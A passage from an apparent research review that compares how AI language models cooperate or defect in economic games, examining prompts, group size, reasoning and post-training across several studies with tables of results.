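| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common-pool resource | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
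| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

These rates appear to give every possible history of play equal weight, which makes the last round count far too much. There is one possible history before round 1, four before round 2 and 4,096 before round 7, so at least three quarters of them lead into the last round, where nearly all selfish strategies defect. With this weighting, Gemini's 14% average in the public goods game could mean cooperation after up to 56% of the histories in earlier rounds, compared with at most 32% for Claude and 36% for GPT. Willis and colleagues report that Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the others in every round of this game except the last. A real match lasted 20 rounds, so the gap in actual play was larger than the table suggests.

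For each model and attitude, the researchers published the public goods strategy closest to the average fingerprint. Claude's typical selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it may cooperate if at least two opponents cooperated in the previous round, but in a group of four the chance never exceeds 50%, and it chooses again each round. GPT's program also starts by defecting, and it defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half its opponents cooperated. A group made up only of GPT's program never cooperates.

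Gemini's typical selfish program also opens with defection, but it starts cooperating more readily. The probability that it does so is 50% if half the group cooperates and 75% if three quarters do. It then keeps contributing until the last round as long as it earns at least 1 unit per round, which happens whenever half the group contributes. Many of Gemini's other selfish programs open with cooperation, so programs like this one have cooperation to respond to.

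### What happens as the selfish share rises?

Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and collective strategies by the same model in every proportion and measured the group's welfare.

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every member was selfish. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once the share of collective members fell to around 40%. GPT's groups with a selfish majority earned almost as little as if everyone had defected in every round.

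In the collective risk dilemma, groups did best when about half the strategies were selfish, because the collective strategies contributed more than the group needed. The shared benefit is worth 2 units, so players average 2 if everyone contributes, but 2.5 if exactly half do and the rest keep their unit. Claude's groups could do well with only 40% collective strategies, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

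In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mixture of strategies. In groups of 64, they reached just 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. All-collective groups of Claude and GPT strategies did well at every size.

### Imitation among users

So far the researchers had set each group's composition. They then let it change, on the assumption that people switch to whatever assistant and instruction seem to work for others. Each simulated user has a model and an attitude, and draws a strategy from that combination's set. After playing in randomly formed groups, user i looks at another user j picked at random and copies both j's model and j's attitude with probability

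1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their scaled payoffs and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful one half the time, and one who is ahead by a full unit 73% of the time. Occasionally a user's model or attitude changes at random, so no combination disappears for good. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

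| Share of users | Public goods, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, selfish | 24% | 8% | 31% | 5% | 1% | 38% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 16% | 13% | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 65% | 38% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| All collective users | 40% | 11% | 18% | 9% | 56% | 19% |
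| Welfare achieved | 65% | 4% | 57% | 23% | 91% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies lost badly in pairs when the model was told to be aggressive, but they dominate two of the three games in large groups. Victims in a group of 64 can't withdraw cooperation from the aggressor alone, as they can in a pair, so being ungenerous hurts the least generous strategies less.

This difference may resolve an apparent conflict that Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open. In his tests of pairs, newer models kept a cooperative bias. Willis and colleagues, who studied groups, concluded in an earlier version of their paper (February 2026) that newer models produced worse outcomes for society when users put individual gain first.

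### Why can groups of four preserve cooperation?

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Some groups of four will contain only collective users, and if these groups do very well, other users will copy them.

Random grouping can't be the whole explanation. Suppose collective users always contributed in the public goods game and selfish users never did. Both types would meet the same mixture of partners on average, but selfish users would earn 1 − 2/n units more per round, where n is the group size. The difference would be 0.5 units in groups of four and 0.97 units in groups of 64.

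Cooperation can spread only if contributing changes what the others do. For example, in a group of four playing 20 rounds, a stricter collective strategy contributes in the first round and continues only while everyone else contributes.

If the other three users are collective, a collective user keeps the group cooperating and earns 40 units. A selfish user in the same position earns 2.5 units in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5, which is 18.5 less than the collective user earns.

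If at least one of the other three is selfish, cooperation ends after the first round anyway. A collective user then earns half a unit less than a selfish one.

If p is the share of collective users in the population, the first case occurs with probability p³. Being collective pays on average if

18.5p³ > 0.5(1 − p³),

which means that p must exceed about 30%. In a group of 64, the other 63 must all be collective, so the condition becomes

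18.03p⁶³ > 0.97(1 − p⁶³),

and p must exceed about 95%. A population that starts half collective is above the first threshold and far below the second. The lower return on each contribution in large groups matters much less. Even if contributing to a failed group cost only half a unit there too, the threshold would still be 94%.

In a large group, a more tolerant strategy could survive a few free riders, but then any one user could turn selfish without ending the cooperation, so nobody would have a reason of their own to keep it going. With a less tolerant strategy, the group collapses almost every time. In a group of four, one user's choice much more often determines whether cooperation continues.

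The programs in the simulation are more varied than these two strategies, and many of the selfish ones sometimes cooperate, so the thresholds only illustrate the mechanism. But they fit the public goods results, where the collective share ended at 40% in groups of four and 11% in groups of 64.

Small groups helped less in the collective risk dilemma. A user whose partners already contribute enough gains a unit by not contributing and still receives the benefit. An all-collective group contributes more than it needs, so a selfish newcomer can easily profit from it.

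The results barely changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. Stronger selection (β = 4) had a larger effect, cutting the collective share in the public goods game from 40% to 18% in groups of four and from 11% to 4% in groups of 64. In the common-pool game, the collective share in groups of four fell to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. This happened because selfish Gemini users made up 87% of the population, and their strategies conserved the resource despite being labelled selfish.

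### Does Gemini resist selfishness or ignore the instruction?

That population of selfish Gemini users is the most striking case of resistance in these studies. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies also did best in the public goods game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated most in pairs. Claude was the most generous model in the donor game but doesn't come first in any of these comparisons.

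But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also wrote the least cooperative collective strategies of the three models in all three games. A model that wrote similar strategies whatever the prompted attitude would seem relatively cooperative under selfish prompts and relatively uncooperative under collective ones. Gemini's separation of 0.9 in the public goods game, half that of the other two models, is consistent with this. The study also had no neutral prompt as a baseline.

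Two details of the measurements make Gemini's collective strategies look less cooperative than they are. First, they often defect in the last round of the public goods and common-pool games, more than the other models' strategies do, and that round dominates the fingerprint. Second, the word "collective" was a poor cue. In the common-pool game, every model's strategies for that word were closer to the selfish ones than to those for the other three collective words. In the public goods game, Gemini's were nearly halfway between the two. But Gemini's collective strategies also failed in large common-pool groups, so measurement doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

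The February version of the study shows that a model can look cooperative because it barely responds to selfish instructions. Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, earned more than Claude, Gemini and GPT in common-pool groups with few collective strategies. But its separation was only 0.1 in every game, so it hardly distinguished "exploitative" from "collective" instructions. It also failed to turn some of its strategies into working code, and the researchers kept only those that worked, which probably favored simple ones.

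DeepSeek R1 is a better candidate for resistance to selfish prompting in that version. Its groups did well in the public goods game when every member was exploitative and reached the maximum when every member was collective. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest separation of the six models in that game, at 1.6. This separation and its aggressive strategies in pairs suggest that the change came with Gemini 3.1, although the two versions of the study used different instructions.

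Insensitivity to the prompt is a weaker explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other almost 100% of the time, and the aggressive instruction clearly changed its strategies but left much of their cooperation in place. This could reflect reluctance to exploit others, or an interpretation of "aggressive" as testing a partner before settling into cooperation. Being aggressive also doesn't necessarily mean maximizing one's own payoff, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies earned more than those of the other three newer models under the same prompt.

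Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's restraint does not carry over to live play either. Han and colleagues found it the most obedient of six models when a single line called it selfish and it chose each move itself. A direct test would have the model write a strategy and then play the same game live, with selfish, neutral and collective instructions in both cases. One fixed model would write all the code.

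## Why do studies disagree about the same family?

Like Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another. Claude cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's ten-round games, in line with Anthropic's other large models, but defected nearly every time in the one-round games of *CoopEval*. Llama contributed almost everything to a public good, yet it usually defected in Affonso's games, where it cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Each model's version was the same in both experiments, so the experiments themselves must explain the difference. Claude's results are fairly easy to reconcile, but Llama's are not.

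### One round or many

*CoopEval* compares six models in four dilemmas. The first is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the second is a three-player public goods game. In the third, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. The cheaper seller takes customers from the other, so each has an incentive to undercut slightly, and following that incentive leads both to $2. Every model received an instruction to maximize its own total points. Every possible combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

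In one-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time.

The researchers then changed the rules in ways that gave even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each model could see what its new partner had recently done. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them by rules that everyone knew in advance, for example cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The models themselves proposed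 and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table shows average earnings over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 | −13 | 9 | 7 |
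| Repetition | 62 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 50 | 54 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 38 | 33 | 28 | 20 | 34 | 40 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 27 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 26 | 32 | 23 |
| Mediation | 86 | 76 | 87 | 85 | 24 | 58 | 70 |
| Contracts | 56 | 83 | 106 | 114 | 45 | 78 | 80 |

These scores measure earnings rather than cooperation, so a model can score well by exploiting others. In the one-round games, the newer models' small gains probably came mostly at the expense of GPT-4o, which lost 13 points. Gemini's scores above 100 mean it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so other models must have been paying it. Claude's low score under contracts is uncertain, with a margin of error of 29 points, but the researchers also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" in those games.

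Studies disagree about Claude mostly because some repeat the game and others play it only once. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point now but risks losing 1 point in each later round, and there are four later rounds on average. A model trying to maximize its points should therefore defect in a single-round game and cooperate in a repeated one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly followed this pattern.

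The weak results for reputation are more surprising, because public gossip raised cooperation to 94% or more for several models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Showing them more history also reduced cooperation, whereas in an earlier experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet's donations grew faster with a longer history. Both earlier experiments used groups of copies of one model, while *CoopEval* mixed six models. The *CoopEval* researchers suggest that when partners keep changing, a few defectors may spoil everyone's interactions, but they didn't separately test a group of identical models.

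They also simulated users gradually moving to the models that earned most. Average earnings rose to at least 99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2 in the one-round games.

### Cooperation in a single round

However, Claude doesn't always defect when a game is played only once. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 490 one-round prisoner's dilemmas written as high-stakes stories. In one, a defense minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers counted how often both copies cooperated.

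| Model | Both copies cooperated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in most of these stories, although they had defected in *CoopEval*'s one-round games. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated far more than Gemini 3 Flash, whereas in Affonso's games it cooperated far less (6% versus 57%). Gemini's results are consistent if it cooperates mainly while its partner can still retaliate. That doesn't explain GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated much more when it had less to gain from cooperating.

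The stories seem to matter more. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of outcomes with the highest combined payoff fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is disastrous. The drop was 15–30 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models ended in mutual defection about 91% of the time on average.

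A model may cooperate in the weapons story to avoid an arms race rather than to benefit the other minister. Avoiding an arms race would be a good reason to accept limits whatever the other side does, and a bare table of points doesn't include that reason. GPT-5.1 wrote all the stories, and its wording may make one choice sound more responsible than the other.

The studies also differed in the goal they gave the models. *CoopEval* told the models to maximize their own points, while the example prompt in Affonso's paper sets no goal. Long and Teplica compared collective, neutral and selfish instructions and found that this wording can matter in a repeated game. But nobody has run Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same one-round game with and without the selfish goal, so we can't tell how much of its defection in *CoopEval* came from that instruction. Affonso planned to test different goals but didn't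 do so at scale.

### What the model hears about its opponent

A single sentence about the opponent can also make a model that would otherwise defect cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used the same one-round prisoner's dilemma as *CoopEval* and again instructed the models to maximize points. They told each of nine models that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten answers at each level.

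When given no similarity level, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given one, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of these six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B (an open model from Google) switched sharply, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed more gradually. The sixth was Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but fell back to zero at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, though its cooperation rose slowly with similarity.

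Many of the models treated the similarity score, s, as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. Suppose the other agent defects whenever it doesn't copy the choice. Cooperating then earns 2 points with probability s and nothing otherwise, while defecting always earns 1. Cooperation is better if

2s > 1,

or when similarity is above 50%. This isn't kindness, and the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. GPT-5.4 Mini instead treated the other agent's choice as independent of its own, which makes defection better even against an exact copy. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right: evidential decision theory supports the first and causal decision theory the second.

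The formula also predicts what happens when cooperation becomes more valuable. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 points, the threshold fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no comparable effect. (The reversals that Han and colleagues found occurred when no penalty exceeded 1.)

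But models didn't always treat the score as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores supposedly calculated from coin tosses or dice rolls, which can't predict how an opponent will play.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially sensitive to wording. Under the original prompt, its cooperation collapsed at high similarity. When the prompt named a test as the source of the similarity score, cooperation kept rising instead. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage difference, the model defected at every level. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could describe the model as a cooperator, a defector or neither.

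### Personas and visible payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested two features of the prompt together. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 one-round scenarios, each choosing between a pro-environmental action and its opposite. The prompt either described each role's motives or only named the role, and it either included a full table of payoffs or left the models to infer the incentives from the story.

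In 41 "green" scenarios, the outcome in which everyone protects the environment was a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was the collectively harmful outcome. The next table shows how often models without a persona reached an equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs visible | Harmful scenarios, payoffs hidden | Harmful scenarios, payoffs visible |
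|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96% | 17% | About 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 53% | About 0% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

With personas, all four models stayed at or near zero in the harmful scenarios, even when they could see the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models follow payoffs without personas. That explanation fits the harmful scenarios but not the green ones. In the green scenarios, protecting the environment was each player's best response if the others did so, yet Qwen2.5 32B usually failed to reach any equilibrium once it could see the payoffs. It may have misread the payoff table, which listed four payoffs for each of 16 outcomes, or taken the table as a cue to act selfishly.

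The 17% success rate also understates each agent's reliability, because a run succeeded only if all four agents chose correctly. If each did so independently 64% of the time, the group would succeed in 17% of runs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that 89% of the equilibria Qwen2.5 32B reached in this condition were harmful, but the success rates they report imply about 61%.

These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current Qwen or Llama models. But the experiment does show why changing one feature at a time can mislead. In the harmful scenarios, removing the persona or showing the payoffs alone barely changed Qwen's success rate, but doing both raised it by 65–90 points.

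### Llama's exceptional result

Llama 3.3 70B's low cooperation rate in Affonso's games is harder to explain than Claude's results, because the model cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' one-round and ten-round games and in most of Cobben and colleagues' stories.

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama almost always cooperated after its opponent had cooperated, but in Affonso's it rarely did, so a different mix of opponents can't explain the disagreement between the two studies.

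The way the options were presented is a more likely cause. Affonso shuffled their order in every round and may also have changed the letter for cooperation. Order alone can affect play. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in a game where two players must pick the same one, models succeeded 10.5 percentage points less often on average. That game may exaggerate the effect, because picking the first option is a sensible way to coordinate. Rerunning Llama in Affonso's games with fixed letters and a fixed order would show whether it still responds strangely to cooperation.

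### Which causes have experiments isolated?

| Possible cause | Changed alone? | Evidence and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One round or many | Yes | *CoopEval*, but only with a selfish goal |
| Description of the opponent | Yes | Kundu and colleagues, mostly in one-round games |
| Opponent's actual play | Partly | *CoopEval* ran every pairing, but Affonso's large models met only fixed strategies |
| Wording of the goal | Yes | Long and Teplica, for four models in a repeated game |
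| Reasoning effort | Yes, for one model | Kundu and colleagues, for Gemini 3 Flash |
| Tier | Yes, as far as outsiders can | Cobben and colleagues, for two pairs of models |
| Number of runs | Yes | Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their test |
| Familiarity of the game | No | *CoopEval* raises it only as a suspicion |

At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at about 50% similarity, in line with the formula. At low effort, it switched over a much wider range of similarity. More reasoning therefore made it follow the incentives more closely, which doesn't necessarily mean it became more selfish. In *CoopEval*'s one-round games, it defected with or without reasoning.

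The effect of model tier depends on the game. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the one-round stories, but the two scored almost the same in Affonso's repeated games. GPT-5 Mini scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 Nano in the stories but only 5 points higher in Affonso's games, where both nearly always defected. Developers may also train their tiers differently, so comparing tiers within one version doesn't isolate the effect of size.

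Using too few runs can change the order of models with similar scores, but it can't explain the largest disagreements between studies. When Cobben and colleagues repeated 278 scenarios five times with 13 models, the overall score varied by only 1.6 points. The prisoner's dilemma scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini varied by 8 points, far less than the 64-point gap between Llama 3.3 70B's results in the stories and in Affonso's games. Repeating the same prompts also can't reveal a bias in their wording.

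Models' familiarity with the game is the least tested cause. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the paper suggests that this game may be either simpler than the others or more common in training data. A bare payoff table might also lead a model to give the standard textbook answer, which is to defect. But removing a story takes away its moral stakes as well as making the game more recognizable, so a better test would compare the textbook version with a newly invented game that has the same payoffs and equally neutral wording.

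### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair comparison would match models by tier and release date and include at least two versions from each family. They would all face the same opponents, with the same payoffs, history and information about when the game ends. The labels and order of the options would vary between games but stay the same within each one. Models would have similar limits on reasoning, and before playing, each would have to identify the option that gives it the higher payoff. Researchers would record refusals separately from defections.

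Studies should test every combination of goal, story and number of rounds, because the effects of these factors may depend on one another. Suppose researchers tested eight models in 12 conditions each, with a neutral, selfish or collective goal, with or without a story, and over one round or ten. With 20 wordings of each condition and five games per wording, the models would make 52,800 decisions against scripted opponents, about as many as in *CoopEval*.

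## How far does post-training explain the differences?

Post-training changes how a model plays, but nobody has shown that it explains the differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Outsiders can't compare those models with their pretrained versions, which the developers keep private. In small open models, where that comparison is possible, post-training lowered cooperation in most games.

### The case from Affonso's data

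The strongest case for post-training starts from Affonso's finding that the 25 models scored much alike in coordination and competition but differed widely in cooperation. Affonso argues that the models reason alike because their developers pretrain them on similar logical and mathematical text, and that they cooperate differently because each developer has its own post-training. Affonso also suggests that constitutional AI may explain why the four larger Claude models cooperate at almost the same rate. In this method, a model revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from AI judgments about which answers fit those principles better.

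Affonso also compared the models' written reasoning, using word frequencies from 41,520 explanations. Each model received a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the model writes more like its developer's other models than like any other developer's. The Claude models scored 0.20 to 0.62, while OpenAI's scored −0.68 to −0.54. Claude models also mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other developers' models.

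But these scores measure how models write, and models with similar styles don't necessarily cooperate at similar rates. The Claude Haiku 4.5 models belong to the Claude cluster even though they cooperate about 30 points less often than the larger Claude models. The clustering also comes only from Claude. The average score across all models was 0.001, and without Claude, models from the same developer were no closer to each other than to other developers' models. Cooperation rates also vary widely among OpenAI's models and among Google's.

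Developers differ in their pretraining data, model sizes and model designs as well as their post-training, and Affonso's comparison can't separate the effects of these. So even if we could predict a model's cooperation perfectly from its developer, we couldn't conclude that post-training caused the differences.

### Do the developers' principles predict the play?

If written principles shape how a model plays, they should help predict its behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should serve the people it works for while remaining honest and considerate towards others. In a negotiation, for example, it should treat the other side decently without representing that side's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business deploying the model, then the user's.

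Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec specifies what to do in a prisoner's dilemma. A considerate negotiator might return cooperation, as the larger Claude models do. But the constitution gives no obvious reason for Claude Haiku 4.5 to cooperate much less than the larger models, or for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to defect in the last round more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that followed the Model Spec closely should play selfishly when told to, yet a selfish persona barely affected GPT-5.4 Nano at most payoff sizes. The principles are too general to explain the results, although training on them could still have effects that nobody would predict from the text.

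### The same models before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, which is impossible for Claude, GPT and Gemini. It tested seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was tested as pretrained, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played one another for 200 rounds. *Coopshift* prompted the models to maximize their long-run points and gave the chance of another round as 99%.

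The table shows cooperation rates, averaged over the tested payoffs, when agents could see up to 40 past rounds. The last row shows the average claim in the traveler's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100, where high claims are cooperative.

| Game | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Further trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
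| Three-player donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Post-training lowered cooperation in every game except the traveler's dilemma, and most of the drop occurred during fine-tuning on examples. The pretrained models also cooperated most in a seventh game, about trust.

Some of the pretrained models' cooperation may reflect near-random choice rather than kindness. In the donation game, they cooperated 53–54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, whether the total benefit to the others was 1.1 or 2.4 times the donor's cost. When contributing to the public good became more expensive, their cooperation fell by only 3 points, compared with about 10 points for both post-trained versions. Post-training may therefore have replaced near-random choices with choices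 that depend on the payoffs. However, random choice can't explain the pretrained models' high cooperation rates in the assurance game, where a project succeeds only if enough players join, or in the volunteer's dilemma.

However, greater sensitivity to payoffs didn't make the models better at the task. The post-trained models earned fewer points than the pretrained ones in the public goods and donation games, although they were prompted to maximize long-run points. With a 99% chance of another round, steady cooperation would have earned them more. They seem to have responded to the immediate gain from defecting and underestimated the points they would lose later.

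Less cooperation doesn't always mean a worse outcome, though. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer gives all three players the benefit, and any extra volunteers bear the cost without increasing it. When volunteering cost 62.5% of the benefit, the pretrained models volunteered 75% of the time and the most heavily trained versions 37%. If players chose independently at those rates, both groups would earn a net average of about 52% of the benefit per player.

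### Longer histories and later training

Liu and colleagues found that extending the history agents could see from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1 point in the pretrained models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 points after further training. They suggest a feedback loop in which one agent responds to a defection by no longer cooperating, its partner does the same, and neither readily resumes.

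The extra decline after fine-tuning appeared in six of the seven models, but its size is uncertain. The published mean and spread imply a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, which barely excludes zero.

Post-training also changed how models responded to being told whether the game would continue. Researchers showed them the same scripted histories and said either that the current round was the last or that another would very probably follow. In the common-pool game, telling models to expect another round raised restraint by 6 points in the pretrained models, 14 after fine-tuning and 25 after further training. A player who understands the value of a long relationship should show more restraint in this case. But in the public goods game, the most heavily trained versions contributed 4 points less when told to expect another round.

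Later training can also reverse an earlier loss of cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. Reinforcement learning for instruction following, which came after the training on human preferences, raised cooperation in both single decisions and repeated games. "Post-training" covers many different procedures, so it has no single effect that could explain all the differences between families.

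Post-training probably also affects whether a model responds to a selfish prompt. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 with and without instruction training. Role descriptions, such as that of a game theorist who plays rationally, tended to have no significant effect on the versions without instruction training. Some apparent resistance to selfish prompts could therefore just reflect weak instruction following.

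We can't learn from the small models what post-training did to Claude or GPT, but we can use them to test the developer's influence. In three of the seven cases, one organization pretrained the model and another post-trained it. For example, the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to make Tülu 3, and Meta has its own post-trained version of the same model. Running both versions in the same games would show how much two developers' post-training can differ when the pretraining is identical.

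### Does training models to reason make them selfish?

Another way to study post-training is to compare models with and without reasoning in the same family. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes this comparison for models from four developers. Each model made 100 choices in one-round games. In the public goods game, four players each decided whether to contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally.

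| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI, reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
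| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32% |

In this prisoner's dilemma experiment, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models behaved almost identically without reasoning but differed greatly when they reasoned. Only Claude still cooperated after reasoning.

The Claude rows are also the only pair that compares the same model with its reasoning feature off and on. The other pairs compare separate models, whose training may differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. Turning reasoning on in a single model has often had little effect. In Affonso's repeated games, for example, it barely changed cooperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The large drops for OpenAI and Google may therefore come from how those companies trained their reasoning models rather than from the extra reasoning before each answer.

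However, extra thinking alone can lower cooperation. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first choice cut cooperation by 58%. The model wasn't retrained, so post-training can't explain these drops. But GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps, and in one published example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so at least some of the lists contained a selfish prompt.

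These games lasted only one round, so lower cooperation may just reflect a model's reasoning that defecting earns more. To see what happens over time, Li and Shirado tested every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, running each mix 100 times for ten rounds. In the prompt, they told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating almost all the time, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. The o1 agents cooperated more when grouped with GPT-4o agents, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free riding, but all agents earned less as the number of o1 agents in the group rose.

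All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to include only the gain from contributing, because the gap is fivefold and doubling contributions can at most double what a group has. If each contribution adds 100 points, four players contributing for ten rounds would gain 4,000 points. The GPT-4o groups got 98% of that and the o1 groups 19%, close to their cooperation rates.

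The o1 groups clearly did worse. Defection is the right answer in a one-round game, but this game might continue, and a reasoning model that recognized this and valued its own points should have tried harder to establish cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found similar free riding in o1-mini. Both results come from OpenAI's early reasoning models, and Claude's results show that reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

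### Training a model to have a chosen preference

Researchers can test directly whether post-training can change cooperation by training a model themselves. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best choices in simple economic games for two kinds of player, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of choices and the reasoning behind them. The first player, *homo economicus*, maximizes its own payoff. The second, *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

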